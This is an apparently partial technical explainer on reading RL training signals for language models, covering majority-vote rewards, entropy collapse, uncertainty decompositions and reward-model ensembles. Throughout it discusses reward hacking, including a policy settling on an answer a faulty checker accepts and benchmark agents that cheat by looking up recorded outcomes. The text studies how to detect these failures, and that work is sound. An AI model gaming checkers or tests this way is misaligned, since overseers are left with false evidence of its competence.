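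The first row also shows that the majority vote can be right even when the success rate is low. The model began with 26% accuracy on the easiest problems, and training on votes raised it to 95%. Most of its early failures probably didn't share a wrong answer, so the right answer could win with a small share of the votes.

Shen and colleagues checked the rewards against the true answers. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, 75% of vote-based rewards were right on the AMC23 competition problems and 61% on the harder AIME24. For another model on MATH-500, about 94% of rewards were right, with slightly lower accuracy at the end of training than at the start. In the last stage of that run, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong responses. The overall accuracy is high despite these errors because, as in the example with 26 scattered answers, every wrong response that misses the pseudo-label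 counts as correctly rewarded.

### When agreement does track correctness

Agreement is informative when the policy's most common answer is already right on nearly all prompts of the kind in question. This tends to hold when the problems are easy for the policy and its errors are spread over many answers. Liao and colleagues found that checking answers with an outside tool helped little on easy tasks, because the checks mostly confirmed the majority answer.

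Agreement is also more trustworthy in a policy that has not been rewarded for it. TTRL gives full reward for repeating a wrong answer, whereas training with an answer key gives none. A modal-answer fraction of 0.95 is therefore weaker evidence after TTRL than before it.

Answers can more easily agree on something false when there are few possible answers. Liao and colleagues tested a small model on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. Each puzzle therefore has only four possible solutions. Training on votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the solutions and those that passed counted for more in the vote, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

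Their method counts each confirmed rollout as several votes. In the group with 18 wrong and 10 right answers, suppose a program confirms four of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. If each confirmed answer counts as five votes, the right answer has 26 votes and wins. On AIME 2024, the maths model scored 20.8% with this weighting and 15.8% with plain votes, even though the checks were only about 73% accurate.

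Shen and colleagues instead trained a separate model on a limited set of marked questions to recognise wrong majorities and right minorities. On the same 92,160 responses, this model made 3,365 reward errors, compared with 5,100 for plain voting. Both methods work because they add information that the votes do not contain.

### Token entropy and answer entropy

Agreement compares finished answers, but the entropy on a training dashboard comes from individual tokens. Before writing each token, the policy assigns a probability π(a) to every token a in its vocabulary. The *token-level entropy* at that point is

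H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy H of the policy's next-token distribution is zero if one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if two tokens have equal probability, and 0.056 if one has 99% and the other 1%. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines *policy entropy* as the average of H over all tokens in the sampled responses. Some methods use entropy as one term in splitting uncertainty into noise and ignorance, but on a dashboard it measures only how spread out the policy's choices are.

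The same formula applied to the probabilities of final answers gives the *answer entropy*, which few training libraries log. It is zero if every rollout ends in the same answer and 0.69 if the rollouts split evenly between two answers. Like the modal-answer fraction, it stays the same if a right answer and a wrong one swap probabilities.

Token entropy and answer entropy can be very different. Suppose a policy always writes the same 200-token solution to 127 × 84, except that it picks one digit of the answer at random, with equal chances of the correct value and a wrong one. Its policy entropy is 0.69/200, or about 0.0035 nats per token, which suggests near certainty, but its answer is right only half the time and its modal-answer fraction is 0.5. A policy that explained the multiplication in a thousand different ways and always finished with 10,668 would have high token entropy and zero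 answer entropy.

A simple identity connects the two quantities. The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of its token entropies. It is also equal to the entropy of the answer plus the remaining entropy of the wording once we know the answer. The wording term can't be negative, so

answer entropy ≤ average response length × policy entropy

For long responses, this limit is very loose. At a policy entropy of 0.07 and an average length of 500 tokens, the limit is 35, while a thousand equally likely answers have an entropy of only 6.9. A low policy entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that the rollouts agree.

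### Why rewarding successes lowers entropy

Verma describes entropy collapse as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of tokens that led to reward, which leaves less for the alternatives. The policy then samples fewer alternatives and finds fewer new ways to succeed, so training reinforces an even narrower set of responses.

The direction of a single update depends on how likely the reinforced token already was. For an update with advantage A, Hao and colleagues show that the sign of the change in entropy is approximately the sign of

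−A(log π + H)

The quantity −log π is often called a token's surprise, and the entropy H is the average surprise at that point in the text. Rewarding a token lowers the entropy if the token is less surprising than average and raises it if the token is more surprising. Penalising a token has the opposite effect.

For example, suppose the policy writes the correct digit with probability 0.9 and a single wrong digit otherwise. The entropy is 0.33. The correct digit has a surprise of 0.11, so rewarding it lowers the entropy, to 0.056 when the digit's probability reaches 0.99. If the policy instead has yet to learn the correct digit and writes it with probability 0.1, the digit's surprise is 2.3. Rewarding it first raises the entropy, to a peak of 0.69 when the two digits are equally likely, and then lowers it to the same 0.056.

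In this example the entropy falls only when the more likely digit also earns more reward on average. If both digits earned the same, the effects would cancel, because the policy writes the common digit nine times as often but each reward for the rare one has nine times the effect. The more likely digit usually does earn more in a policy that already succeeds often, because the outputs it favors are mostly the ones that earn reward. The calculation uses only reward and probability, so a wrong digit that the checker accepts lowers the entropy in the same way.

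Experiments support this account. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained a policy only on its correct responses, and stayed high when they trained it only on incorrect ones. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also concluded that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

The clipping limits in the training objective affect entropy too. With the usual upper limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% gains nothing further in an update after it reaches 1.2%. A token at 90% never meets the limit, because it would reach 100% first, so the limit holds back only the less likely tokens. When Jin and colleagues raised it to 0.28, entropy stopped collapsing and even increased. They also found that entropy was lower when the training set was smaller. Two equally skilled policies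 can therefore have very different entropy curves because of a setting or a dataset.

### Entropy collapse and test scores

He, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) found in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that faster entropy collapse generally went with worse test scores. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on competition mathematics and programming. When they updated the model once per batch of rollouts, entropy declined gradually and scores improved steadily. With two or four updates per batch, entropy dropped close to zero within a few steps, and scores stopped improving consistently.

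That comparison doesn't show that low entropy caused the worse scores. Every update after the first on a batch uses rollouts from a slightly outdated policy, and He and colleagues suspect that this outdated data caused most of the harm. In a more convincing experiment, they kept four updates per batch but added an entropy bonus whose weight increased whenever entropy fell below 0.2. Entropy stayed up and test scores improved. Since the number of updates was the same, preserving entropy seems to have helped in itself.

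The bonus is hard to set by hand. A weight of 0.005 prevented collapse in one of their experiments but made entropy rise out of control in another, until the model stopped working. With a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another. Verma had the same trouble with fixed bonuses. High entropy can therefore mean that a run is failing, and a policy that writes nearly at random is no more competent than one that repeats a mistake.

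Later work found no general rule connecting entropy with performance. Jin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter maths model and calculated rank correlations between its entropy and its test results. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

| Test | Correlation of entropy with average accuracy | Correlation of entropy with pass@64 |
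|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Average accuracy was higher at lower entropy on programming, but at higher entropy on instruction following. On four of the five mathematics tests, entropy correlated more strongly with pass@64 than with average accuracy, which makes sense because pass@64 benefits from varied attempts. These correlations don't show what entropy causes, because many quantities change together during training. A score that improves over time will correlate with any quantity that falls over time.

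In the same study, Jin and colleagues deliberately kept entropy around its starting level with an adjustable bonus. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus, where accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off as entropy collapsed. A policy can therefore become more competent without losing entropy.

### Confidence after entropy collapse

Collapse also makes the policy's probabilities less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO, both had higher probabilities, and the gap between them was smaller.

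Jin and colleagues then varied the entropy bonus. A negative bonus, which speeds up the collapse, increased the overconfidence and narrowed the gap further, while positive bonuses reduced both effects. They call the problem miscalibration. When a calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. They measured something slightly different, how well confidence separates right responses from wrong ones, which is more useful for judging a run. Their result means that confidence rises during training while becoming a poorer guide to correctness.

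### A search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070

Verma describes in detail one collapse, in a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search tool. Its policy entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. These are the logged start and end values, and the published curve interpolates between them, so we can't tell from this run whether the fall was smooth or sudden.

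If every token were a choice between two options, an average entropy of 0.188 would correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 5%, and 0.070 to about 98.7% and 1.3%. In practice, most tokens are almost certain and a few are uncertain. The same averages would arise if 27% of tokens at the start and 10% at the end were even choices between two options, and the rest were certain.

Verma reports that the rollouts in each group became alike, the variance of their rewards shrank, and learning stalled, although the run didn't crash and still appeared to be working. An asymmetric clipping limit only delayed the collapse. A later version held entropy steady by blocking updates to the tokens where high probability and high advantage coincided most strongly. This fits the explanation above that entropy falls when likely tokens also earn more reward.

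Entropy collapse and the loss of reward variance occurred together in this run, but one doesn't imply the other, so Verma goes too far in also arguing that they are a single failure. Reward variance disappears when a policy masters its prompts, and answers within a group can differ even when average token entropy is very low, as in the solution with one uncertain digit.

The starting entropy of 0.188 was already below the floor of 0.2 that He and colleagues tried to maintain in their model. Entropy has no universal danger threshold, because its typical value depends on the model, the kind of text it writes, and the sampling settings. A fall in entropy within one run, measured on the same prompts with the same settings, is therefore easier to interpret than its absolute level.

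### Mastery, a fixed mistake or a settled exploit

Suppose three policies have each settled on one answer to 127 × 84. The first multiplies correctly and writes 10,668. The second always drops a carry and writes 10,568. The third has learned from the off-by-one checker to write 10,669. All three can have very low token entropy on their solutions.

| Answer in every rollout | Modal-answer fraction | Answer entropy | Reward from the off-by-one checker | Reward from a majority vote |
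|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,668 (mastery) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,568 (fixed mistake) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,669 (settled exploit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Agreement and reward together are more informative than either alone, because the checker gives low reward to a policy that repeats the same wrong answer. High agreement with low reward means that the policy is stuck, since its groups on this prompt provide no learning signal. If the reward came from a majority vote, the repeated mistake would earn full reward. High agreement with high reward could mean that the policy has mastered the problem, is exploiting the checker, or has only memorised the answer 10,668.

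Agreement makes it easier to check whether the answers are correct. If 61 of 64 rollouts give the same number, one multiplication by hand settles whether all 61 are right. The 61 solutions may still reach that number in different ways, so checking the method requires reading several of them.

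## Splitting uncertainty into noise and ignorance

A predictor may give a rollout a 50% chance of earning reward for two reasons. The outcome may be a coin flip, as it is when a policy guesses at yes-or-no questions, or the predictor may have seen too few similar rollouts to make a better prediction. Researchers call uncertainty from randomness in the outcome *aleatoric* and uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

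A single predicted probability can't separate noise from ignorance. The usual remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and will often differ where the data don't. An engineer running PPO could train several copies of its reward-predicting network, but GRPO doesn't train such a network, so the whole ensemble would take extra compute.

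Which variation counts as noise depends on the predictors' inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention because the same variation can fall under either heading, depending on the type of model and its inputs. Suppose a policy fails only on multiplications that involve carrying. A predictor given only the number of digits must treat these failures as noise, but one given the digits themselves can learn to predict them.

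### The two standard decompositions

Suppose M ensemble members each predict whether a rollout will earn reward. Member m gives a success probability p_m, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome with success probability p, the entropy formula reduces to

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, so an even chance has an entropy of 1. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

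h(p̄) = (1/M) Σ h(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' predictions and serves as the aleatoric part. The second term, I, is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the choice of member and serves as the epistemic part. It equals the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from p̄, so it is zero only when all the members agree.

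The other decomposition uses variance: total variance equals the average member variance plus the variance of the member means. For a yes-or-no outcome, member m's prediction has mean p_m and variance p_m(1 − p_m), so

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m) + (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The algebra is the same as for splitting a batch's reward variance into within-prompt and across-prompt parts, but with ensemble members in place of prompts. The variance version also works for graded rewards.

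The table applies both formulas to an ensemble of two.

| Predicted chance of success | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |

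The first three ensembles have the same average prediction, 0.5, and the same total uncertainty. Only splitting that uncertainty into noise and ignorance shows that both members of the first pair predict 0.5, while the members of the second pair make conflicting predictions.

The last row could describe 127 × 84 after a policy has learned to answer 10,669, which the off-by-one checker accepts. Both members learned from the checker's verdicts and correctly predict a reward. A policy that multiplies correctly 99% of the time would produce the same row.

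### Ensembles that predict the range of returns

In games and robotics, rewards arrive over many steps, and the quantity to predict is the *return*, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) adapted the variance decomposition to networks that predict quantiles of the return. For example, a quarter of returns fall below the 25% quantile.

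Let y_i(θ) be the estimate of quantile i from a network with parameters θ. The two parts are

epistemic = average over i of Var_θ[y_i(θ)]

aleatoric = variance over i of E_θ[y_i(θ)]

where E_θ and Var_θ are the mean and variance over networks that fit the data plausibly. The epistemic part measures how much the networks disagree about each quantile. For the aleatoric part, one first averages the networks' estimates of each quantile and then measures how widely the averages spread. The two parts add up to the variance of all the quantile estimates from all the networks.

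Clements and colleagues proved that the spread of a single network's quantiles, used without an ensemble, is a biased estimate of noise. Suppose a state always gives a return of 5, but the agent has never visited it and the network outputs quantiles of 3, 5 and 7. Their variance is 2.67, although the return has no noise. Errors in the individual quantiles push them apart, and with only one network, we can't distinguish this from real variation in the return. The bias disappears only if every quantile is off by the same amount, which leaves the spread unchanged.

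Two networks, A and B, are enough to remove this bias:

epistemic ≈ ½ · average over i of (y_i(A) − y_i(B))²

aleatoric ≈ covariance over i of y_i(A) and y_i(B)

If the two networks make independent errors, the errors cancel on average in the covariance. For example, if A outputs 2, 5 and 8 and B outputs 4, 5 and 6, the covariance gives a noise estimate of 2, and half their mean squared difference gives an epistemic estimate of 1.33. A's variance alone would have given a noise estimate of 6, and B's would have given 0.67. However, the noise estimate is unbiased only on average over plausible networks, and any mistake that both networks make remains in it.

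Clements and colleagues tested the correction on a small grid with a cliff. The agent lost a point for each step and gained ten for reaching the goal. A path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, but wind knocked the agent off 5% of the time. A safe path always returned 4. Two cautious agents subtracted half the estimated standard deviation of the noise from each action's expected return, and both learned to take the safe path. The agent that measured noise by one network's spread overestimated it, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often while learning.

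On five simplified Atari games, an agent with the caution switched off used only the epistemic estimate to decide when to explore. It scored higher than a similar agent that explored at random, even though at the end of training it still chose something other than its best-rated action 10–20% of the time. Random exploration at that rate hurts performance, so the estimate was probably directing exploration to useful places. That makes the estimate a good guide to what an agent has yet to learn about its rewards. The games' scores were the goal, so the experiment couldn't test whether the estimate responds to a wrong reward.

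### Tests on unfamiliar states

If epistemic uncertainty measures ignorance, it should fall as an agent gains experience and rise when the agent meets something new. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) tested both predictions on three simple control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. It added four uncertainty methods to the same learning algorithm and created unfamiliar states by replacing the agent's observations with random noise.

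| Method | Did epistemic uncertainty fall during training? | Did it detect the random states? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | No | Poorly |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units to imitate an ensemble) | No | Poorly |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Very well |
| Posterior network | Yes | Very well |

For the three methods that failed the first test, the uncertainty estimate rose or never settled. The two methods that detected random states are designed to give higher uncertainty farther from the training data. A posterior network, for instance, estimates how common similar states were during training and assigns high uncertainty where they were rare. The ensemble's poor result is serious because random noise is about as unfamiliar as an input can be. In these tasks, an observer could not have used the trend in ensemble disagreement to tell how much the agent had learned.

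The ensembles were still useful for choosing actions. Agents that explored using epistemic uncertainty learned faster than those using aleatoric uncertainty, and they got more reward in altered versions of the tasks. So a signal can help an agent explore even if it isn't reliable enough to judge the agent's competence.

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to get several predictions without training extra networks. The method suits agents that learn both a *value function*, which predicts the return from a state, and a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward. The value function gives one estimate of a state's value directly. A second estimate adds the reward the model predicts for one step to the discounted value of the predicted next state. Looking further ahead gives more estimates,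 and the standard deviation of all the estimates is the *model-value inconsistency*.

Suppose the value function estimates a state's value at 8. The model predicts a reward of 1 followed by a state valued at 10, and the discount is 0.9, so the one-step estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The two estimates would be equal if the model and value function were perfect, so the gap of 2 means that at least one of the two functions is wrong. Filos and colleagues left one corner of a small grid out of the training data. The estimates disagreed in that corner, and with longer look-ahead the disagreement spread to other cells.

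Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the model predicts no reward anywhere and the value function is zero everywhere, they agree no matter how much reward the environment gives. Both can also be accurate about a reward that is itself wrong. Standard GRPO runs for language models have neither component, so this check can't be applied to them.

### Replay and errors that all members share

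Many reinforcement-learning agents store past experiences and train on them repeatedly, often replaying the ones they predicted worst. If a reward is random, the agent will keep predicting it badly and replaying it without learning anything. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead gives priority to experiences with high epistemic uncertainty relative to noise.

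Members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong value. Suppose every member predicts a return of 3, while the actual returns average 5 with a variance of 1. The members' disagreement is zero, but the average squared error is 1 + (5 − 3)² = 5. Subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves 4, the square of the shared mistake. To account for such mistakes, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues first added the distance between the predictions and the training target to their estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

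On 57 Atari games, the new method clearly outperformed agents using the older priority rule, including those with ensembles. Further comparisons separated the effect of the rule from that of adding an ensemble. The correction should help anyone using an ensemble to judge a run, because it reveals confident errors in predicting reward. It can't reveal errors in the reward, since the target comes from the same reward. Once every member correctly predicts that the checker will accept 10,669, their distance to the target is also zero.

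### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. It compares two beliefs about a success rate. Under the first, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. Under the second, the rate is either 0 or 1, with even odds. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both, but mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first belief and 1 bit for the second, even though the second rules out nearly every possible rate.

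The numbers make more sense as a narrower measure of how much one more rollout would reveal about the success rate. Under the second belief, a single rollout reveals the rate. Under the first, it helps only a little, and estimating the rate precisely would take many rollouts. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as a measure of how far additional data could reduce uncertainty about a prediction. Mutual information is therefore a sensible way to choose which prompts to sample next, but it is less suitable for measuring how much an evaluator already knows about a policy.

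If every rate is considered equally likely, the formula assigns the remaining 0.72 bits to noise, the aleatoric part, before anyone has seen a rollout, even though the policy might be perfectly consistent. Wimmer and colleagues add that the two parts can't simply sum to the total if the measures behave as they should. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum, so on a shared scale subtracting one from the other leaves nothing for noise, even when the outcome is noisy. The difference is therefore at best a lower bound on the noise.

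Their experiments with image classifiers showed a similar problem. They trained the classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available images, which changes how much a model can learn but not how noisy the images are. In three of four cases, the estimated noise still started high and fell as the amount of data grew. An early fall in estimated noise during a training run may likewise mean only that the predictors have improved.

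In another experiment, they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels. Accuracy fell sharply, while the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. This is a weaker objection, because shrinking an image destroys information that training can't recover, so most of the added uncertainty is aleatoric.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account. For a yes-or-no outcome and a large number n of training examples, they show that

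I ≈ V / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability, V is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible models, and I is in natural units, which are 1.44 bits each. V shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the mutual information does too, as a measure of ignorance should.

The formula also explains another of Wimmer and colleagues' complaints, that mutual information can change when a set of beliefs shifts without spreading out. Two members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.029 bits, while two that predict 0.75 and 0.95, which are just as far apart, have 0.061 bits. Jain and Bates consider this reasonable, because uncertain predictions about a nearly certain outcome leave more to gain from learning.

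They also studied why ensembles work when every member trains on the same data. Models can differ because of their data sample or because of randomness in training, such as their starting parameters. In their deep-learning experiments, training randomness accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty, and an ordinary ensemble captures that part. The theory assumes independent examples and a model family that contains the truth. A policy in training changes its own data at every step, so the 1/n rate is only a rough guide for it.

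### Variance for each answer

Another reply is to apply the variance decomposition to one answer at a time, treating "the outcome is this answer" as a yes-or-no event. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) adopt this label-wise version in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* and say it avoids the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found.

Variance fixes the shifting problem, since the pair 0.4 and 0.6 and the pair 0.75 and 0.95 both have an epistemic variance of 0.01. But it also gives its highest score to conflict rather than complete ignorance. Epistemic variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, when every success rate is equally likely, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

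Grünefeld and colleagues use the decomposition to estimate uncertainty from a single language model. Their epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient of the predicted probability, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the model's parameters. They tested whether uncertainty could separate right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, whose questions involve conflict between plausible answers, the combined aleatoric and epistemic estimate had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. This was modest, but the best of the methods they compared. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the combined estimate was near chance. The pattern suggests that sensitivity to parameters also reflects conflict more than missing knowledge.

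### When the right answer varies

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define epistemic uncertainty by its distance from the truth. If p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, then

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

Here H(p*), the entropy of the true answers, is the aleatoric part. KL(p* ‖ p), which measures how far the model is from the truth, is the epistemic part. Calculating either term requires knowing p*, so the practical question is whether the model's entropy or ensemble disagreement can serve as a proxy for the KL term.

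When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −log p(right answer). A model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much on the right answer, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. But low entropy implies low epistemic uncertainty only with high probability, and only if the model is accurate on average. Anyone using low entropy as evidence of competence would therefore have to establish the model's accuracy first.

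When a question has several valid answers, even the first guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a model gives two answers a 50% chance each. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if the truth is also an even split, but one bit if one answer is always right. Tomov and colleagues proved that no function of the model's prediction can tell these cases apart. Ensembles have the same problem. If two members predict success probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next rollout and the true success rate is 0.5, their mutual information is at its maximum even though their average is exactly right.

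To measure the effect, the researchers estimated true answer distributions for about 3,000 ambiguous questions by counting how often each fact appeared in Wikipedia. They scored each method on how often it correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, so random guessing would score 0.5. The ensemble combined three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges cover the six models they tested.

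| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* (several) | AmbigQA* (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard of truth, since a model could know every valid answer without matching how often each one appears in text. But counts from two other text collections mostly agreed with Wikipedia's, and the drop is large for every method. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the uncertainty estimates even tended to be lower when the model was more wrong, because a model that is confident on such questions has probably missed some valid answers.

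In a training run, how much these failures matter depends on what the ensemble predicts. If it predicts whether the next rollout will earn reward, they are a real concern, because the policy samples its responses at random and the outcome is noisy. If it predicts whether a deterministic checker will accept a particular finished response, the answer is fixed, so disagreement among the ensemble's members is easier to interpret as ignorance.

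### The shrinking of epistemic uncertainty in large models

Ensemble disagreement can also shrink for a reason unrelated to knowledge, as Kirsch demonstrates with ensembles of ensembles. Suppose the predictions of independently trained networks have variance V. If we average them in groups of 12, the variance between groups is V/12. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but the averaging hides it. As the groups grow, their predictions converge and the mutual information between them falls to zero.

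Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them pictures of house numbers. As he combined the classifiers into larger groups, the groups disagreed much less with each other, and their disagreement gradually became less useful for identifying the unfamiliar images.

Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a single large network, whose many units may act as an ensemble that averages itself. In tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less even though their accuracy was about the same. He also extracted differing sub-models from larger networks and recovered some of the lost uncertainty. These results support the idea, though he acknowledges that other explanations could fit them.

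The collapse may be less harmful than it sounds. In the digit experiment, the wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from unfamiliar pictures of clothing, even though the uncertainty scores of the two sets were closer together. The scores shrank but kept their order, so a fixed alarm threshold chosen on a small model could fail on a large one. Low disagreement in a large model is also weaker evidence of knowledge than the same level of disagreement in a small one.

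### Noise, familiarity and competence

If the estimate is sound, high aleatoric uncertainty about reward means that success on a prompt is unpredictable. The erratic solver and the guesser both have one bit of this uncertainty. Low aleatoric uncertainty means only that the outcome is predictable, and that outcome can be failure, as it is for a policy that always drops a carry.

Noise is more informative when its true level is known independently of the training run. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) uses simulated tasks in which hidden factors help decide the outcome, so even a perfect predictor sometimes fails. In one example, a description of a research paper implies an 86% chance of acceptance. The best possible forecast is "accepted", which over many such papers is right 86% of the time. Agents that looked up the recorded outcomes scored 100%, but when the same predictions were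 scored against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy was below the best achievable. A score slightly above this ceiling could be luck, but a perfect score over many noisy cases is strong evidence of cheating. Few training tasks have a known ceiling, although a developer could add some that do.

Low epistemic uncertainty is the part most easily mistaken for competence. It means that the predictors have been trained on enough similar cases for their reward predictions to agree. If the rewards come from the off-by-one checker, more data will make the predictors more certain that 10,669 passes, and their mutual information will shrink towards zero, as expected in theory. The two developers with identical records but different standards of correctness would get identical ensembles.

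Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Position* that most current methods for language models in general measure the internal consistency of a model's outputs, not their correctness, and so can create a false sense of safety. For methods based on repeated sampling, this agrees with the evidence from majority votes, where answers became nearly unanimous as accuracy fell to zero.

The decomposition works for any outcome, so the remedy is to change what the ensemble predicts. Members trained on audit results would estimate the chance that a response is correct. For 10,669, they could agree on a probability near zero while members trained on the checker's verdicts agreed on 0.99. Both ensembles would have low epistemic uncertainty, and the gap between their predictions would reveal the exploit. For kinds of response the audits never covered, the first ensemble would have to extrapolate,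 and its members might still agree even though no audit data supported their predictions.

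## Disagreement among reward models

When the score comes from a learned reward model, developers can train an ensemble of several such models, score each response with all of them, and combine the results. They can also monitor the spread of the scores as a warning sign, or use it to lower the reward for responses the models rate differently.

Both uses rely on the models disagreeing about unfamiliar responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), for example, treats a high standard deviation across the models' scores as a sign that a response lies outside their training data. For graded scores, this standard deviation serves the same purpose as mutual information does for yes-or-no predictions.

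### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores R₁, …, R_k, with average R̄. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for the final reward:

mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σ R_i

worst case: min(R₁, …, R_k)

variance penalty: R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (R_i − R̄)²

The weight λ sets the cost of disagreement. The table applies the rules to three responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

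| Scores | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 from all five | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One model overrates the first response, so the mean ranks it above the better second response. The other two rules correct this. The third response is the worst, but all three rules give it the highest reward because every model overrates it.

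The variance penalty gives the first response a reward of 1, below every individual score, so the worst-case rule isn't always the most cautious. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may not suit another.

The scores must also be comparable across models. Training on pairs of responses determines only the difference between the two scores, so two models could agree perfectly about which responses are better while one scores everything 10 points higher. The variance would then be 25 with no real disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) prevents this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

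### A controlled test with a "gold" reward model

Testing whether an ensemble prevents reward hacking requires knowing the true quality of thousands of responses, and human ratings are expensive. Coste and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model with seven billion parameters as true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on pairs of responses labelled by this "gold" model. In the main experiments, each small model had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion.

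Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, but with different random starting values in the final layer and a different order of examples. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time, so the researchers ran each experiment once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped.

The first test used *best-of-n selection*, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. With n as high as 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when labels were noisy. As n grew, the gold score never declined under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it eventually did under the mean when labels were noisy.

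When the policy was trained with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score but didn't prevent it on their own. Adding a KL penalty on drift from the starting model, with a weight of only 0.01, prevented the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, and the final gold score was lower. A likely reason is that the ensemble's scores are most reliable near its training data, and the KL penalty keeps the policy there.

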